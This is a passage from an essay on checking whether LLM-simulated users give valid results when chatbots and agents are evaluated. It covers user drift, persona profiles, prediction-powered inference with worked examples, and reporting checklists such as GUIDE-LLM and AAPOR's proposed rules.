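Evaluators can first change the model that plays the user and keep everything else the same. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had six models play the customer in τ-bench's shop, with the same plain instructions and with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The agent's success rate was 50.9 percent with GPT-5-mini as the customer and 77.2 percent with either GPT-4o or GPT-5, a much wider range than the 9 points in *Lost in Simulation*. This test can show that a result depends on the simulator, but not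 which simulator is right. Even simulators that produce the same result, as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did, may share the same faults.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) also recommends rewording the instructions. Its guidance, *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), warns that if small changes like these alter the conclusions, the model may not be suited to the task.

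To measure the size and direction of a simulated human's error, evaluators need a matched sample of real people who attempt the same tasks with the same version of the system. The design of *PRISM-X* (2026) can also help locate the source of the error. *PRISM-X* built a simulated user from each participant's demographics and self-description. In one condition, the simulated user ranked four AI models after reading the participant's own conversations with them. In the other, it talked to the models itself before ranking them. If the simulated users' rankings agreed with the participants' only in the first condition, the fault would probably lie in how the simulator converses.

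A comparison of simulated and real users should include a bad system. *ConvApparel*, by Meshi, Balog and colleagues, collected people's conversations with both a good shopping recommender and a deliberately poor one. A simulated customer who is pleased with everything might match people's reactions to the good recommender and differ from them only on the poor one.

The choice of tasks can also make a simulator look better than it is. If a model saw the tasks in training, its agreement with people on them may not carry over to new tasks. Hullman and colleagues note that in a review of 53 studies comparing language models with human subjects, only one had used new scenarios. They propose defining the full set of relevant scenarios in advance and randomly choosing which ones people attempt. The result holds for that set even if the model has memorized some of it, but not for scenarios outside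 it.

Evaluators can use the same human data to compare spread as well as averages. Suppose a warmer chatbot raises people's trust by 1 point on a ten-point scale, and their ratings typically vary by 2 points. Researchers often divide an effect by the spread, which here gives 0.5. If simulated users show the same 1-point rise but vary by only 1 point, the result doubles to 1.0, even though the average change is correct. But the experiment with random noise in simulated patients' answers showed that matching the spread is not enough.

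Evaluators can train a classifier to tell real conversations from simulated ones, then count how often it labels new ones correctly. The classifier may find differences that nobody thought to measure. *VISTA* (2026) used four people instead, who labeled the user in each of 300 conversations as a human, a bot or uncertain. Both people and programs may rely on a harmless difference, such as punctuation. They may also do poorly even when the simulation has a serious fault. In the pharmacy example, 20 of 100 real customers were reticent and none of the 100 simulated ones were. A classifier that labeled every reticent customer real and every other customer simulated would be right 120 times out of 200, or 60 percent. That is not much better than guessing, even though the lack of reticent simulated customers caused the wrong chatbot to rank first.

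Some evaluators have experts rate realism instead. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), five of the project's own experts rated the simulated users from 1 to 10. Experts can spot absurd behavior this way, but not an unrealistic mix of users.

Breaking errors down by group can reveal problems that cancel out in the total. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which language models reproduced 77 percent of the main effects from human experiments overall, but only 42 percent on sensitive topics such as race and gender. However, estimates for small groups are imprecise. If only 10 of 200 participants are over 75 and the chatbot fails with 12 percent of people that age, chance would typically move the measured rate by about 10 percentage points. Evaluators therefore have to recruit extra people from the groups they are most worried about. They also can't break errors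 down by a trait that nobody recorded.

After release, evaluators can check whether any simulated conversation produced the same kind of failure as each serious incident. If none did, the test left out a kind of user or situation. Incidents can involve people nobody thought to simulate, but incident reports, like the crash records that exposed the limits of crash-test dummies, come only after someone has been hurt. Evaluators can't calculate a failure rate from these reports unless they know how many similar conversations went well, and people who never realize they received bad advice won't report it. AAPOR also advises researchers to rerun a fixed set of cases from time to time, because a provider may change the underlying model without changing its name.

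### When the test changes the person

Developers often use simulated users to compare two versions of a chatbot. Lin, Yun and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Intervention*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, that a simulated user given the same persona can act like a different person with each version. They call this user drift. It can make the comparison unfair, even though giving both versions the same personas looks fairer than a randomized trial, which relies on chance to make two groups of people similar.

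Their example is a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to a health coach. If the coach discusses his exercise in technical terms, the model may start to play a serious athlete. If the coach speaks generally, it may play someone less active. If the less active man reports being more satisfied, his coach may be better, or the model may be playing someone easier to please.

In a simulation, changing the coach can also change what sort of person the client was to begin with, which can't happen with real people who are randomly assigned. The language model infers whatever the persona leaves out from the whole conversation, including the coach's side of it. It learned from text in which different kinds of people have different conversations. Athletes, for example, are more likely than most people to have technical ones, so a technical coach may get a more athletic client. The simulated experiment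 therefore loses the benefit of random assignment, and Lin and colleagues recommend treating it as an observational study, like a comparison between two real coaches whose clients chose them.

Suppose that athletes rate any coach 6 out of 10 and inactive men rate any coach 8. If the simulator plays an athlete with one coach and an inactive man with the other, the second coach wins by 2 points even though the two are equally good. In general,

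true effect = measured effect − effect of drift

and drift can either create a difference or hide one. It is one reason why a simulator's errors may not cancel when evaluators compare two systems.

To diagnose drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about something that the chatbot could not have changed, such as race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call this a negative control outcome. Each question goes to a separate copy of the conversation, so it can't influence the main result. The researchers then measure how far the answers differ between chatbots A and B:

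TVD = ½ Σ |P(z | A) − P(z | B)|

TVD stands for total variation distance, and P(z | A) is the share of simulated users who give answer z after talking to A. If 70 percent say they are Democrats after talking to A and 50 percent after talking to B, and the rest say they are Republicans, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Chance alone will usually produce a distance slightly above zero.

A small distance is reassuring only if the question concerns a trait that might drift. With one model, conversations about a book hardly changed the simulated users' demographics, but changed whether they said they had heard of the book before. In a test of a mental health chatbot, for example, evaluators might ask simulated users how long they have been ill.

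Lin and colleagues tested six models in two kinds of experiment. In one, simulated people read a leading statement about immigration and then answered a survey question. In the other, they talked to an AI agent that either praised or criticized a book or film. Drift appeared across the models in both, although two of the smaller, older models showed little of it when discussing films. More capable models may drift more because they are better at inferring a coherent person from context, so a newer simulator won't necessarily drift less.

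The researchers correct the bias by adding detail to the persona. After both versions of the conversation, they ask the simulated user for further details, such as a favorite genre. They pool the answers from both versions, pick one at random and add it to the persona for both. They then start again, and repeat this until the distance is small enough. Sharing the chosen answer keeps the two simulated users alike, and picking it at random avoids always favoring the person whom one of the chatbots evokes.

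This worked for most models in the survey and for many in the conversations. Adding region, income, education and marital status initially made drift worse for several models in the survey, while questions closely related to the topic reduced it. The measured effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had been distorting them. But the experiments had no human comparison group, so they show that the simulated users in the two conditions became more alike but can't show whether the measured effect came closer to the effect on real people.

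### Borrowing real people's habits

Another way to correct a simulator is to base its personas on real behavior. Researchers have given simulated patients real symptom profiles, and Zhu and colleagues at Salesforce based personas on real users' writing style. They had GPT-4o turn each user's messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, into as many as 15 instructions with examples. One instruction is to write "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, followed by sentences in which the user did so. This produced 7,275 profiles.

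To test the profiles, GPT-4o played the users in 600 real conversations, first with only each user's goal and then with the profile too. GPT-4o also judged whether the simulated user matched the original. The researchers removed any examples taken from the conversation being simulated.

| Feature | Match with goal only | Match with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Writing style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
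| How the user shares information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pacing | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Technical expertise | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

The averages are inflated because expertise was already easy to match. Excluding expertise, the profiles raised the average match from about 7 to 33 percent, which still leaves a mismatch about two times out of three.

Handwritten instructions about how a simulated human should behave tend to make it exaggerate. When told that it was "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B added stage directions for sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was upset. With instructions of this kind, GPT-5-mini's average message grew from 514 to 1,218 characters. τ-bench includes such instructions, and when Zhu and colleagues removed them, the agent's average success rate on retail tasks rose from 61.4 to 68.4 percent. Adding randomly chosen real profiles then lowered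 it to 64.9 percent.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this drop to the difficulty of handling real communication styles. That is plausible in some cases. One terse simulated customer left out which reservations to cancel, and the agent canceled four instead of two. In another case, the customer was supposed to keep demanding a refund and never cancel, but the simulator was playing a hesitant person and agreed to cancel at the first opportunity. This was the simulator's error, but it counted against the agent. Since no people attempted these tasks, the study can't show whether 64.9 percent is closer to the human result than 68.4 percent.

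The profiles also reproduce the gaps in the data. WildChat's users are mostly young and educated, and only 38 of the profiles are for people aged 55 or over. Even those ages are uncertain, because the researchers often inferred them, and only 30 of 54 inferred ages were right in a check. Kantharuban and Mueller use a method that learns a numerical representation of users and can generate new users instead of choosing from a list. This might fill gaps between the people in the data, but there is little reason to trust it for people unlike any of them.

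### Correcting the score instead of the simulator

If evaluators can measure a simulator's error, they can correct the result without making the simulator more realistic. Prediction-powered inference does this by combining a large set of simulated cases with a small matched set that both real and simulated users attempt. Hullman and colleagues give the general formula, which for a failure rate is

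corrected rate = h − λ × (s_matched − s_all)

where h is the system's failure rate with people in the matched set, s_matched is its rate with simulated users in the same set, and s_all is its rate in the large simulated set. The weight λ determines how much the simulation influences the result.

Suppose a chatbot fails in 5 percent of 10,000 simulated cases. In 200 matched cases, it fails 24 times with people (12 percent) and 12 times with simulated users (6 percent). With a weight of 1, the corrected rate is 12 − (6 − 5) = 11 percent. The chatbot fails with simulated users slightly more often in the matched cases than in the large set, so the matched cases are probably a little harder than average. The formula therefore lowers the human failure rate by 1 percentage point.

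The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. For the 10,000 simulated cases alone it is only 0.2 points, so the 5 percent estimate is very precise but wrong. For the 200 human cases alone it is 2.3 points. Whether combining them helps depends on how often the chatbot fails in the same cases with both kinds of user:

standard error² = Var(y − λs) / n + λ² × Var(s) / N

Here y is 1 if the chatbot fails with the person in a case and 0 if it doesn't, s is the same for the simulated user, Var is the variance, n is 200 and N is 10,000. If the chatbot fails with both in 10 cases, the outcomes differ in 16, and with a weight of 1 the standard error is √(0.0764/200 + 0.0475/10,000), or 2.0 percentage points. If it fails with both in only one case, the outcomes differ in 34, and the first variance rises to 0.1664. The standard error is then 2.9 points, larger than it would be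 without the simulation.

Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the weight that makes the standard error as small as possible:

| Cases in which both fail | Standard error with a weight of 1 | Best weight | Standard error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 points | 0.75 | 1.9 points |
| 1 | 2.9 points | about 0 | 2.3 points |

A single shared failure is about what chance would produce if the human and simulated results were unrelated (200 × 0.12 × 0.06 = 1.4), so the weight should be near zero. At a weight of 1, the simulation improves the estimate only if at least eight of its 12 failures also occur with people.

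When the simulated set is large, the best weight for the simulated results is nearly the same as the slope of a line that predicts human results from simulated ones. In the Oxford medical trial, the slopes for naming a relevant condition were close to zero, so this method would have given the simulated patients almost no weight.

The method allows for an inaccurate or biased simulator, but it assumes that the matched cases come from the same population as the large set and that nobody tuned the simulator on either. Volunteers from a recruitment website may not resemble a product's users, in which case evaluators also have to reweight the results. A correction for all users won't correct the rate for older users unless enough older people took part.

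The gains have been modest so far. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combination was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 percent. Another study, which started with 100 human responses, gained up to 14 percent. My example with 10 shared failures is much more optimistic, since the 200 human cases would be worth about 287 at the best weight. Hullman and colleagues also point out that researchers who have collected enough human data to estimate the bias may no longer need the simulation. But where each human session is expensive, as in a health study, even a small gain may be worthwhile.

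### How much validation is enough?

Hullman and colleagues argue that when researchers want to confirm a hypothesis, a model's past agreement with people is not enough to justify simply replacing people with the model, even if it is very accurate. They cite a demonstration in which a model labeled data with 90 percent accuracy. Estimates of a relationship based on those labels could still be off by roughly 30 percent, and their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

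Researchers can instead simulate first and test the most promising results on people. This is safer, but models tend to exaggerate effects, so many promising results may turn out to be false. For safety testing, I think missed failures are more worrying, because researchers may never look for them in the human tests.

*Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, a methodological guide from 2025, similarly accepts simulation for early exploration when participants are hard to recruit, but considers later validation with members of the community essential. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that Prolific's researchers reached much the same conclusion after trying to reproduce the survey answers of 996 Americans. Prolific makes its money from human participants, so it has a financial interest in that conclusion.

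AAPOR advises researchers to set an acceptable level of performance before they use a model, test the model separately for each new task, and keep testing it afterward. When simulated respondents replace people, AAPOR considers it ideal to include at least some humans for comparison.

### What researchers have to report

GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist for behavioral science, is the closest thing to a general reporting standard. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues introduced it in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, keeping an item only if more than two-thirds of a panel of 80 experts voted for it. Researchers who use it report the exact model version, its settings, the full instructions, and whether people checked the output. Some papers already use the checklist, including *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026).

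The *GUIDE-LLM* checklist makes a simulation easier to repeat, but doesn't require evidence that it is valid. Comparing the model with other models, checking for bias and considering whether the test material was in the training data are all optional, because these items fell short of the two-thirds threshold. Researchers can also answer "No" to the template's item on human validation. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that summarize clinical evidence, follows two medical checklists in its reporting, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART.

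AAPOR has proposed stricter rules for surveys. Researchers would have to state how many humans responded, what the AI did, and whether and how anyone validated its work. They could not describe simulated people as "participants" or call the results a "poll". AAPOR also discourages reporting the number of simulated respondents, since that number is a poor indicator of quality and the responses may not be independent. As of May 2026, its members had yet to vote on the proposed rules.
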